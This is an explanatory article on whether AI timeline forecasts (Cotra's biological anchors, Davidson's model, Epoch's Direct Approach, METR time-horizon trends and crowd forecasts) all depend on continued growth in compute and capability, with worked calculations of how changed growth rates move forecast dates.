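# Do AI timeline methods all depend on compute and capability scaling continuing?

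## What are the methods, and what do they assume about scaling?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a particular level of ability. Some forecasters ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that does most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Others ask about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or about narrower milestones inside AI companies. To estimate dates, some forecasters calculate how much computing power a milestone needs, some extend the trend of a test score, and some pool the judgement of many people.

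These methods sometimes give nearly the same year. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development, compared three ways of dating the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The three methods use the length of coding tasks that models can complete, how much AI speeds up engineers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, found that the three dates were close together and took this as a mild sign that the forecast was robust. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the AI Futures Project, described the three answers as arriving "independently". But all three methods rely on the same model. Each estimates how much computing power, adjusted for better software, an automated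 coder would need, and the model's single projection of computing power and software turns that estimate into a date. An error in the projection would therefore move all three dates together.

The same pattern appeared in November for a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, defined as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) extended several trends and got dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, while a fuller model gave February 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the commentator thezvi, noted that the answers differ somewhat but all point to a large acceleration soon, though he put the chance of such a system in 2027 at a little under one half. It matters whether these similar dates are several pieces of evidence or one piece counted several times.

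### Three families of method

In a compute-anchor model, the forecaster estimates how much computing power a milestone needs, projects how much developers will be able to use each year, and finds the year in which the supply meets the requirement. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model based its requirement on estimates about the human brain and evolution. The Direct Approach, a later model from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, bases its requirement on scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's performance and the computation used to train it. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that Epoch's default settings extrapolate historical trends and give 2036 as the median year for transformative AI. Epoch did not present those defaults as its staff's overall view.

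In trend extrapolation, the forecaster plots a performance score over time and extends the line until it reaches a level that stands for the milestone. The research nonprofit METR measures the best-known such score, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kokotajlo's simplest forecast of the automated coder extends engineers' productivity in the same way. He guessed that AI made them 2 times as fast in August 2026, that the gain above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028. The calculation uses no figure for chips or computing power, so the method appears to assume nothing about them.

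Crowd forecasts pool the judgement of many people, who may have used a model, a trend, a historical comparison or each other's opinions. One example is LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the panel's definition of AGI as a system that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median date for AGI was 2050. Lee compares this with the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, which predicted AGI in 2027 but did not define it. The two dates may differ partly because the forecasts mean different things by "AGI".

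### Compute, algorithmic progress and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train AI systems, run them or experiment with them. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication, on decimal numbers. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 model took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Because these quantities change so much from year to year, forecasters often describe them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten.

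Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If it is 5x a year, matching a model that took 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train last year takes 10²⁶ FLOP this year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some reference year.

Suppose a developer uses 5×10²⁶ FLOP for a training run in the reference year and five times as much, 2.5×10²⁷, for another a year later. If software has become five times as efficient in the meantime, the second run has an effective compute of 1.25×10²⁸ FLOP, 25 times that of the first. After two years at these rates, effective compute is 625 times that of the first run.

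The result is sensitive to the rates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a short research note by Thomas Kwa, multiplies compute by software efficiency in the same way. Kwa also assumes 5x a year for software but only 2.6x for compute, so his effective compute grows 13x a year, or 169x over two years. He calls his parameter values educated guesses and names how to measure algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties behind timelines.

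To say that software has become five times as efficient, a researcher has to find two equally capable models and compare the compute used to train them, and judging them equally capable requires some test. The AI Futures Project makes this point about its own forecasting model, which now displays the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch combines from many benchmarks, instead of effective compute. The group also increasingly doubts that a single number for training compute determines capability. A forecast in units of effective compute therefore already depends on a benchmark, even if its author has not extrapolated one, and this matters when its result agrees with that of another method.

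Algorithmic progress also uses up compute, because researchers have to run experiments to find better methods. The paper *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats the time horizon as a function of effective compute and borrows a standard economic model of ideas for the software part:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the level of the algorithms, E is the compute used for experiments, β sets how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth of A depends on E^λ / A^β. For that growth to stay steady, E has to keep rising, and in the long run A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If the growth rate of E halves, the growth rate of A eventually halves too. The paper's assumption that experiments are the only input is strong. Kwa's model also includes human researchers, but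 their weight is only 12% to 35%, and compute makes up the rest.

### How fast the trends ran in late 2026

The rates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated on 5 November 2026.

| Trend | Growth | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5x a year | 5.2 months | since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x a year | 9 months | since 2024 |
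| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49x a year | 1.7 years | since 2023 |
| Best ECI score | 14 points a year | does not apply (steady gain) | since September 2024 |

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5x a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49x yearly gain from better chips gives about 5.2x, close to the 5x in the table. Measured in orders of magnitude, spending supplies roughly three quarters of the growth and better chips the rest, although the series cover different years and the match is only approximate. Training compute also grows twice as fast each year as the computing power of newly sold chips, so the largest training runs must be taking a growing share of the world's chips or lasting longer. Neither can go on indefinitely, but Epoch AI expects the trends to continue through 2030.

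Unlike the other rows, the ECI gains a fixed number of points a year, while compute multiplies. If effective compute grows 25x a year, or 1.4 OOMs, then a gain of 14 points a year means about 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. With Kwa's 13x, it means between 12 and 13 points.

### What "scaling continues" assumes

People who say that scaling will continue may mean any of three claims, and one of them can fail while the others hold.

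The input assumption is that compute for training and research keeps growing at about its recent rate. Whether this has held so far depends on which input is measured. Growth in sales of new computing power has slowed from roughly 6x in 2023 to about 2.5x a year since, but Epoch estimates that training compute for the leading models has stayed on its trend of 5x a year. Capability growth did not slow with sales, as the ECI frontier kept rising by 14 points a year after September 2024.

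The conversion assumption holds that each multiplication of effective compute will keep adding about as much capability as before. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, show how much that gain can vary. Since OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, the ECI frontier has gained 14 points a year, while models without reasoning gained 6. Without this technique, developers could have bought the same chips and gained less than half as much. A forecaster can still keep the conversion rate constant by counting reasoning as algorithmic progress, which raises effective compute instead. The AI Futures Project does something similar. It models the ECI as a straight-line function of the logarithm of effective compute, so conversion is constant by construction and any shortfall in capability has to appear as slower software progress. This convention is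 reasonable, but it means that data can hardly contradict the conversion assumption, and the risk of error moves into the estimate of algorithmic progress.

The endpoint assumption is that the capability researchers measure leads to the milestone they are forecasting. On 17 November 2026 Epoch AI reported a test of six models, among them Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on ECI, a broad index of capability. One organisation's tasks cannot settle whether this assumption holds, and a later model may pass. The AI Futures Project has a similar doubt about time horizons. It says it does not know what length of task would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would.

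Compute and the ECI were both on trend in the month Epoch's test produced its result, so checking the curves would not have revealed the problem. The compute models, the extrapolations and the crowd forecasts each need testing against all three assumptions.

### Delayed or refuted

When one of these assumptions breaks, the forecast is delayed if the path still leads to the milestone at a later date. It is refuted if the path doesn't lead there, or if the milestone slips past every date the forecaster treated as plausible.

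If a milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows 25x a year (5x from training compute and 5x from software), the milestone arrives after 2.1 years. If training compute grows only 2.5x a year and software keeps its pace, it arrives after 2.7 years, a delay of about seven months. If training compute stops growing and software still improves 5x a year, it arrives after 4.3 years, a delay of more than two years. That delay could become very long, because software progress would itself fade once experimental compute stopped growing.

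Kwa's note assumes that compute growth will slow. Compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029, and from 2030 its yearly growth falls gradually from 2x to 1.25x. His median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is still 2032. If he makes new software improvements much harder to find, the date moves to about 2034, and he concludes that it would pass 2036 only if automation were also very slow. He makes an exception for progress that "hits a wall", meaning that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, no new architecture appears, and the companies find nothing else worth spending on. That requires the input and conversion assumptions to fail at about the same time.

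A failed endpoint assumption is worse for a forecast than slower growth. If no finite time horizon amounts to an automated coder, extending the trend line another ten years does not help, and the date it gave was not an estimate of when an automated coder would arrive.

When a forecast states probabilities, whether a late arrival counts as a delay or a refutation depends on how wide the forecaster's range was. In August, the three AI Futures authors forecast when an automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance by November 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Halstead's corresponding dates were January 2029 and January 2050, and Lifland's were January 2030 and October 2070. An arrival in 2045 would therefore be a long delay within Halstead's and Lifland's ranges, but it would refute Kokotajlo's forecast. All three forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically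 feasible, so a government-imposed pause would leave them untested.

Trends can also accelerate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR report of 5 November which concluded that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI itself. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the report implied AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November, and they moved their dates for a superhuman AI researcher into 2027. The August forecasts had come from several methods that agreed with one another, but the biggest reason for revising them was this one report about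 a single company.

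## How do models built on compute get from a trend to a date?

Most compute-anchor models follow the structure of a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. The foundation had asked her when human-level AI would arrive (Scott Alexander, *Biological Anchors*, 2022). When she posted the draft, Cotra warned that she had not yet settled many of the inputs.

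### The requirement

In 2020 nobody knew how much compute a transformative system would need, so Cotra used six quantities from biology as anchors. Each anchor gives an estimate of the compute needed to train such a system with 2020 algorithms. Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | computation in one brain from birth to adulthood | 5% |
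| Neural network, short horizon | a brain-sized model that learns from examples lasting seconds to minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | the same model with examples lasting hours to days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | the same model with examples lasting up to years | 15% |
| Genome | a model with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10% |

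Cotra's weights on the anchors add up to 90%. She kept the other 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are far too low, according to Epoch AI's summary of the report.

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a person needs 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, to become a skilled adult, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, with about 10²³ FLOP, which is within a factor of ten of that total. GPT-3 was still far less capable than an adult, which is a good reason to give this anchor little weight. The evolution anchor is the largest, at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* tries to check this figure by a different method. Nearly all of it comes from nematodes, a group of tiny worms, because there have been so many of them.

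The three neural-network anchors together carry 65% of the weight, and they differ in how long the model must work before it gets feedback. For the same number of training examples, year-long examples require about 30 million times as much compute as one-second examples, because a year contains about 3×10⁷ seconds. The compute requirement therefore varies by more than seven OOMs depending on the length of the tasks a transformative system must learn.

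Cotra combined the anchors into one probability distribution. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and its writer doubts that the report should narrow anyone's uncertainty by much. Alexander viewed the anchors more favourably in his 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He says that the high and low anchors cancel out, so keeping only the brain-sized model with tasks of hours to days barely changes the result. That supports the middle of the distribution, but it doesn't make the date more reliable, because Cotra compared all six anchors with the same projection of future compute, and an error in that projection would affect them all.

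### The projection

Cotra projected how much the largest training run would cost, how much compute a dollar would buy, and how much more efficient algorithms would become. A system becomes affordable in the first year t when

S(t) × P(t) × A(t) ≥ R

where S is spending in dollars, P is FLOP per dollar, A is the gain from algorithmic progress since 2020 and R is the requirement with 2020 algorithms. The left side is effective compute.

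Cotra assumed that spending would grow quickly during the 2020s and more slowly later, until one training run cost about 1% of the largest economy's yearly output. She also capped algorithmic progress. For the evolution anchor, she assumed the compute requirement would halve every two years, from 10⁴¹ FLOP in 2020 to a floor of 10³⁶. At that pace it reaches the floor after about 33 years, and then only more spending and cheaper chips can close any remaining gap.

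Because R is a distribution, the model gives a probability for every year. If effective compute reaches 10³⁰ FLOP in some year, the chance that a transformative system is affordable by then equals the share of the distribution below 10³⁰. In a later update, Cotra (2022) gave the original results as roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. She said these were close to her overall view at the time, because other ways of thinking about timelines had not changed her estimates much. In August 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

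The growth rate also determines how quickly the probability builds up. Suppose, to simplify, that the distribution is spread evenly over 20 OOMs, so each OOM holds 5% of the probability. If effective compute grows 3.6x a year, the forecast gains about 2.8 percentage points a year. At 10.7x, it gains about 5.1. Two forecasters who use the same brain-based distribution can therefore disagree by decades because they expect effective compute to grow at different rates.

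### An illustration: a gap of 12 OOMs

Alexander describes the gap in Cotra's model as about 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Starting from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP, the requirement is therefore near 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If effective compute multiplies by g each year, covering 12 OOMs takes 12 / log₁₀(g) years. The table illustrates this with constant growth and a single requirement, and none of its dates is Cotra's forecast.

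| Case | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cross | Counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends that Epoch measured (3.6x compute, 3.0x algorithms) | 10.7x | 11.7 | about 2032 |
| Growth that Cotra and Davidson expected | 3.6x | 21.6 | about 2042 |
| Compute stops in 2020, algorithms continue | 3.0x | 25.2 | about 2045 |

The middle row gives a date about eight years before Cotra's actual median, partly because her growth rates slowed over time while the illustration holds them fixed. In the last row, if algorithms improve 3.0x a year, they supply nearly as much growth by themselves as Cotra expected from algorithms, chips and spending together. A world that stopped adding compute in 2020 would then reach the requirement before Cotra's median date. This overstates what algorithms could do alone, because researchers need growing compute for experiments and probably could not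 sustain 3.0x for 25 years without it.

In this formula, an anchor that is wrong by one OOM moves the date by about one year when compute grows 10.7x a year, and by 1.8 years when it grows 3.6x a year. This is why Alexander can think that Cotra's horizon lengths were all wrong by at least an OOM and still say that it made little difference. An error in the growth rate changes the time needed for each of the 12 OOMs.

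### What Davidson changed

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model of how quickly AI would go from doing some human work to doing all of it. He kept Cotra's central idea that experts in 2020 could have trained AGI with the ideas and algorithms they had, given enough compute and two to five years to experiment with it. He set the compute needed with 2022 algorithms at about 10³⁶ FLOP.

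In Cotra's model, spending and algorithms follow paths that she set in advance. Davidson instead made their growth depend on what AI can already do. As AI systems automate more tasks, investors spend more on them, and the systems do part of the research on chips and software. The FLOP gap is his term for the increase in compute needed to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating 100%. His central estimate for it was 4 orders of magnitude, with another 2 to go from 1% to 20%.

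In the research part of the model, each doubling of research input produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, so if input grows by a factor i in a year, efficiency grows by i^1.25. In Davidson's original settings, research input grew by a little under 20% a year before AI began to help, so efficiency grew about 1.25x a year. For efficiency to grow 3x a year, input has to grow 2.4x a year.

According to Alexander, the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. It also makes the date depend more on the trends than Cotra's did. If compute grows faster, AI reaches 20% automation sooner and then speeds up growth further. If compute stalls before that point, developers get neither the additional chips nor the feedback. An error in the early growth rate therefore gets larger as the model runs.

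Like Davidson's model, Epoch's later GATE model takes its training requirement from Cotra's method and adds the automation of AI research, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The AI Futures Project's own model develops this approach further.

### What the Direct Approach changed

The Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu introduced at Epoch AI in 2023, also projects growth in compute, but it doesn't use biology to estimate how much is needed. Instead, it estimates how much compute a language model would need before a reader could no longer tell its work from a skilled person's, over a text as long as the task requires.

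The argument starts from how well a model predicts text. Let ε be the average amount by which its prediction of each word is worse than the best possible prediction. An ideal judge collects evidence at a rate of ε per word, so the number of words K that the judge has to read before detecting the machine is proportional to 1/ε. According to scaling laws, ε falls as a power of training compute C:

ε ∝ C^(−α), and therefore K ∝ C^α

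A model needs 10^(1/α) times the compute to pass as human over a text ten times as long. If α were 0.2, for illustration, that would be 100,000 times. Human judges notice less than an ideal judge, so the method adjusts for that. A forecaster then chooses the length of text that stands for transformative work, such as a scientific paper, and finds the compute required.

The result is an upper bound on the compute required, since a model might do a scientist's job well without writing exactly as a scientist would. This holds only if indistinguishable text means equal ability at the job and the scaling law continues far beyond the range in which researchers measured it. The scaling law is a clear improvement on a guess about brains because researchers can test it on real models. Epoch AI describes four components that users can adjust: investment, hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress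 and the compute requirement. Cotra's model has the same first three, and only the requirement differs in kind. The Direct Approach gives 2036 and Cotra's model gives 2050, partly because of the different requirement and partly because the Direct Approach uses newer estimates of the three shared trends.

### Where the dates went wrong

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's model with Epoch's data on the years since 2020. Alexander relays the comparison, most of which also applies to Cotra's model. Cotra and Davidson were close on how fast companies would raise their spending and how fast compute would get cheaper. They ignored the length of training runs, which has also grown. They greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting about 1.3x a year when Epoch measured about 3.0x. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, and it grew 10.7x. Crox's own figure for the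 original setting of Davidson's interactive model was even lower, at about 2.5x.

Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between 3.6x and 10.7x. Cotra had said she spent the least time on this part of the model. Her main evidence was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who took six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and retrained each until it matched AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute needed had halved roughly every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7x a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative models, because the image-recognition researchers had optimised directly for a narrow test with a clear score, whereas nobody could yet train a transformative model and measure it.

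Her worry was reasonable, but adjusting for it made her forecast worse. The downward adjustment accounts for a little under a third of the error in algorithmic progress, measured in OOMs. If she had used the unadjusted 1.7x, growth in the illustration would have been about 4.7x a year, and crossing 12 OOMs would have taken 18 years instead of 22. Most of the error came from the evidence itself. Alexander explains that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the simple gains, and matching AlexNet was easy by 2019.

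Critics also question the 3.0x, saying that Epoch's method overstates algorithmic progress, for instance because some improvements help existing models but do not carry over to larger ones. For his most conservative scenario, Crox lowered the rate to 1.5x. Combined with 3.6x for compute, that gives growth of 5.4x a year, halfway between what Cotra expected and what Epoch measured. At that rate, crossing 12 OOMs takes about 16 years.

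Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives AGI in about 2030 once Crox replaces its growth rates with Epoch's, but Crox also re-estimated how much of AI research and development existing systems could already do. The model's default date for full automation of the economy is about 2040, and Epoch's growth rates alone moved it to late 2034. Crox estimated that the best models of late 2024 could do 2.5% of AI research and development, within a range of 1% to 10%, and acknowledged that the figure was hard to ground in data. Combined with Davidson's 6 orders of magnitude from 1% to full automation, this estimate lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to about 2×10³² FLOP, and that change alone moved the date to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028. Crox then built three scenarios, two of them with slowing growth rates, which gave 2026, 2027 to 2028, and 2035. The 2030 date is their approximate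 average.

The new growth rates account for about half of the correction, and a judgement about what current AI can do accounts for the rest. Little time remains for Crox's aggressive scenario, in which AI fully automates all tasks by the end of 2026.

Alexander is somewhat reassured that 2030 "matches the current vibes", meaning what other forecasters now expect. But AGI has not arrived, so he is comparing one forecast with others, many of which also use Epoch's measurements. He can check the growth rates in Cotra's model against reality, but he can't yet check its compute requirement.

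Cotra's and Davidson's dates were both too late because the trends ran faster than they had assumed, and Davidson's more detailed treatment of automation did not reveal the error. A forecaster who now assumes growth of 10.7x a year risks predicting a date that is too early. xAI's Grok 4 used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and five years of progress at 3.0x a year multiply that by 243, for an effective compute of about 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP. Developers had by then covered about half of the 12 OOMs. The remaining six would take a little under six years at 10.7x a year and nearly eleven at 3.6x.

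Two years after Cotra published the model, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, said it was overconfident. It used single values for algorithmic progress and for the rate at which compute gets cheaper, though both were uncertain and could change over time. With a range for each, the model would have shown a larger chance of early arrival. Alexander notes that Cotra's version gave less than a 10% chance of arrival as early as the current median forecast. The model's uncertainty about brains, which spread its compute requirement over 20 OOMs, did not make up for its fixed growth rates.

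### Is it only Moore's law?

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, objected that Cotra's complicated model amounted to one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but people often use the name loosely for the steady fall in the price of compute. If compute keeps getting cheaper for long enough, developers can eventually afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution.

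We can test this with Cotra's own calculator. The chance of transformative AI by 2100 was 78% with the price improvements she predicted (roughly seven OOMs), 52% with about three OOMs, and 34% with none. The price trend therefore accounts for more than half of the probability, but each OOM of cheaper compute adds only about six percentage points, as one would expect when the compute requirement covers a range of 20 OOMs. Nostalgebraist was right that a few growth rates decide the answer but misjudged which one would matter most by now.

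Alexander replied that Moore's law is one of many background assumptions, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that the model still usefully calculates a date from them. The calculation is useful because people who all accept Moore's law can still give very different dates, and the model shows what each of them must believe about spending, algorithms and the requirement. But the meteor is a poor comparison. A forecaster can leave meteors out because they are very unlikely and have nothing to do with AI, while the price of compute is an input that Cotra estimated, and a different estimate gives a different date. That price also appears in Davidson's model and in the Direct Approach, so agreement among the three doesn't protect against an error in it.

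Alexander thinks Moore's law ended up mattering little, because AGI seems likely to arrive before the law breaks down. It has mattered little since 2020, when spending began growing much faster than compute prices fell. But it would matter more if spending reached its limit before there was enough compute for AGI, because cheaper chips would then have to supply most of the remaining growth in compute.

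Nostalgebraist also mentioned, almost as an aside, that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was based on one paper about image classifiers. This proved the more important criticism. Alexander agrees and says Nostalgebraist was right about the kind of weakness the model had.

### Could a new paradigm make the calculation irrelevant?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, rejected the method itself. He doubted that the computation in brains or in evolution tells us how much a machine needs, since engineers might find a design that needs much less. He also expected a change of paradigm, which a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. Nobody could build a working aeroplane in 1900 and several people could by 1920, but no amount of extra effort with the methods of 1900 would have made up for the missing ideas.

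Part of his argument rested on "Platt's law", the observation that people tend to predict AGI about thirty years from when they are speaking. Cotra's median was almost exactly thirty years away. Holden Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that comparisons with earlier biological forecasts did little to undermine the report, which he saw as a tool for informing timelines. The later evidence favours Karnofsky on this point. Faster growth rates move the same calculation to the early 2030s, so the thirty years came from the inputs Cotra chose, not automatically from the method.

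The argument about paradigms is harder to settle. Alexander says that no paradigm shift had occurred by 2026 and that scaling laws had mostly held. He counts only one relevant break in trend since Cotra wrote, the faster growth of time horizons from 2024, when reasoning models began to use much more compute while answering. He considers it too small to be the shift Yudkowsky meant.

Reasoning models deserve more weight than that. The ECI frontier has risen more than twice as fast with them as without them, and Cotra's formula has no term for compute that a model uses after training. But developers found the technique while scaling up the same kind of neural network, and a forecaster can count it as algorithmic progress afterwards, though nobody could have predicted it from Hernandez and Brown's data. Yudkowsky's objection therefore holds against the claim that a compute model can foresee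 changes in method, but it has not held against the claim that compute was the right thing to measure in these six years.

He also had a simpler reason for expecting AGI before the 2050s. Either deep learning would succeed quickly, or researchers would have decades to look for something better and would probably find it. Alexander thinks this reasoning was basically right, and it is a good argument against a late median. But it doesn't point to a particular year, and someone who believed it in 2020 could not have used it to choose between 2028 and 2045.

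### Which assumptions the models need

The dates from all of these models depend on the input assumption, but none of the models requires compute to grow forever. Cotra and Davidson both built in a slowdown. Slower progress makes the date later, but there is still a date as long as some progress continues. The illustration has six OOMs left. If physical compute stopped growing now and algorithms kept improving 3.0x a year, the wait would be 12.6 years instead of just under six.

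The conversion assumption is harder to see because each model uses it in a different place. Cotra's model assumes that efficiency gains on measurable tasks carry over to a transformative system. Davidson's model also depends on each OOM automating a predictable share of tasks, and the Direct Approach depends on the scaling law continuing. If an OOM of effective compute bought only half as much capability from now on, developers would need 12 OOMs instead of six, which would take 11.7 years at 10.7x a year. Halving the conversion rate would therefore delay the date almost as much as losing all growth in compute, but the change would not show up in data on chips or spending.

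The endpoint assumption is that a system trained with the required compute would be transformative. Cotra partly allows for its failure by giving a 10% probability to all the anchors being too low. The assumption remains uncertain, as Crox's recalculation shows. He and Davidson used the same model and the same 6-OOM gap from 1% to full automation, but their compute requirements differ by nearly four OOMs. Covering that difference would take between three and four years at growth of 10.7x a year, and between six and seven at 3.6x. Better data on chips, spending or algorithmic efficiency would not settle which requirement is closer to the truth.

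## Do benchmark and time-horizon trends depend on compute growth?

Trend extrapolation may depend on compute growth even though it uses no compute figures. If increases in compute caused most of the past rise in scores, scores will rise more slowly when compute growth slows, and extrapolating them is not an independent check on the compute models.

METR's time horizon is the best series for examining whether these trends depend on compute growth, because it goes back to 2019 and three researchers have worked out how slower growth should affect it.

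### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking a shell script out of a list of four files, and the longest take more than a working day. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most tasks and used the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as each task's length. Each AI model attempted every task about eight times, without human help.

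Models succeed more often on tasks that take people less time. METR describes this for each model with an S-shaped curve:

p = σ(k · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the task's length, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%. The bracket is zero when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which was four to six times shorter for the models in the study. Neither horizon is the time a model spends working. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

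Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. A straight line here means a constant doubling time, which they estimated at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The data run from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of 2 seconds, to o3 in April 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the method estimates horizons without using release dates, so it doesn't assume the exponential growth found in the data.

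Neither step uses data on compute. If every developer had used a tenth of the compute and got the same scores, the trend line would be identical.

### Current values and doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded its task set to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The first four values below come from that release. The last is the estimate Cotra (2026) gave in March, when she worked at METR, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

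| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR corrected a fitting mistake in March, so its current figures for the first four differ somewhat from these.

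The doubling time depends on the period and on the tasks:

| Period | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For the longest period, METR had to reuse the old values for the oldest models, which partly explains the agreement in the top row. Shorter periods show faster growth but include fewer models to measure it with. The measured growth rate also depends on the benchmark. Kwa and colleagues' method gave a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from public software projects, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024.

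METR trusts the slope of its time-horizon trend more than any single horizon, because an unusually hard or easy set of tasks shifts every model's horizon together. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), supports this. It allowed for uncertainty in the time humans take on each task, which METR treats as exact, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the long tasks look shorter than they are, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

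The slope also matters most for a forecast. Kwa and colleagues calculated this for o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At a doubling time of 218 days, models reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1. If o1's true horizon was only half as long, the date is 0.6 years later. If doubling takes twice as long, it is 4.8 years later. An extrapolated date is therefore most sensitive to changes in the doubling time, and a change in compute growth is an obvious possible cause.

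### How compute enters the trend

Kwa and colleagues wrote in an appendix that the compute behind the most impressive models had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2. They expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, with extra work on algorithms making up part of the loss. They did not calculate how much growth would slow.

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker did, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They begin by assuming that a model's horizon Y depends on its effective compute, A · C, where C is training compute and A is the level of the algorithms. Both horizons and compute had grown at steady exponential rates since 2019. Within their model, those two facts together imply that the relation is a power law:

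Y ∝ (A · C)^γ

They estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. Written as growth rates, the power law becomes

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

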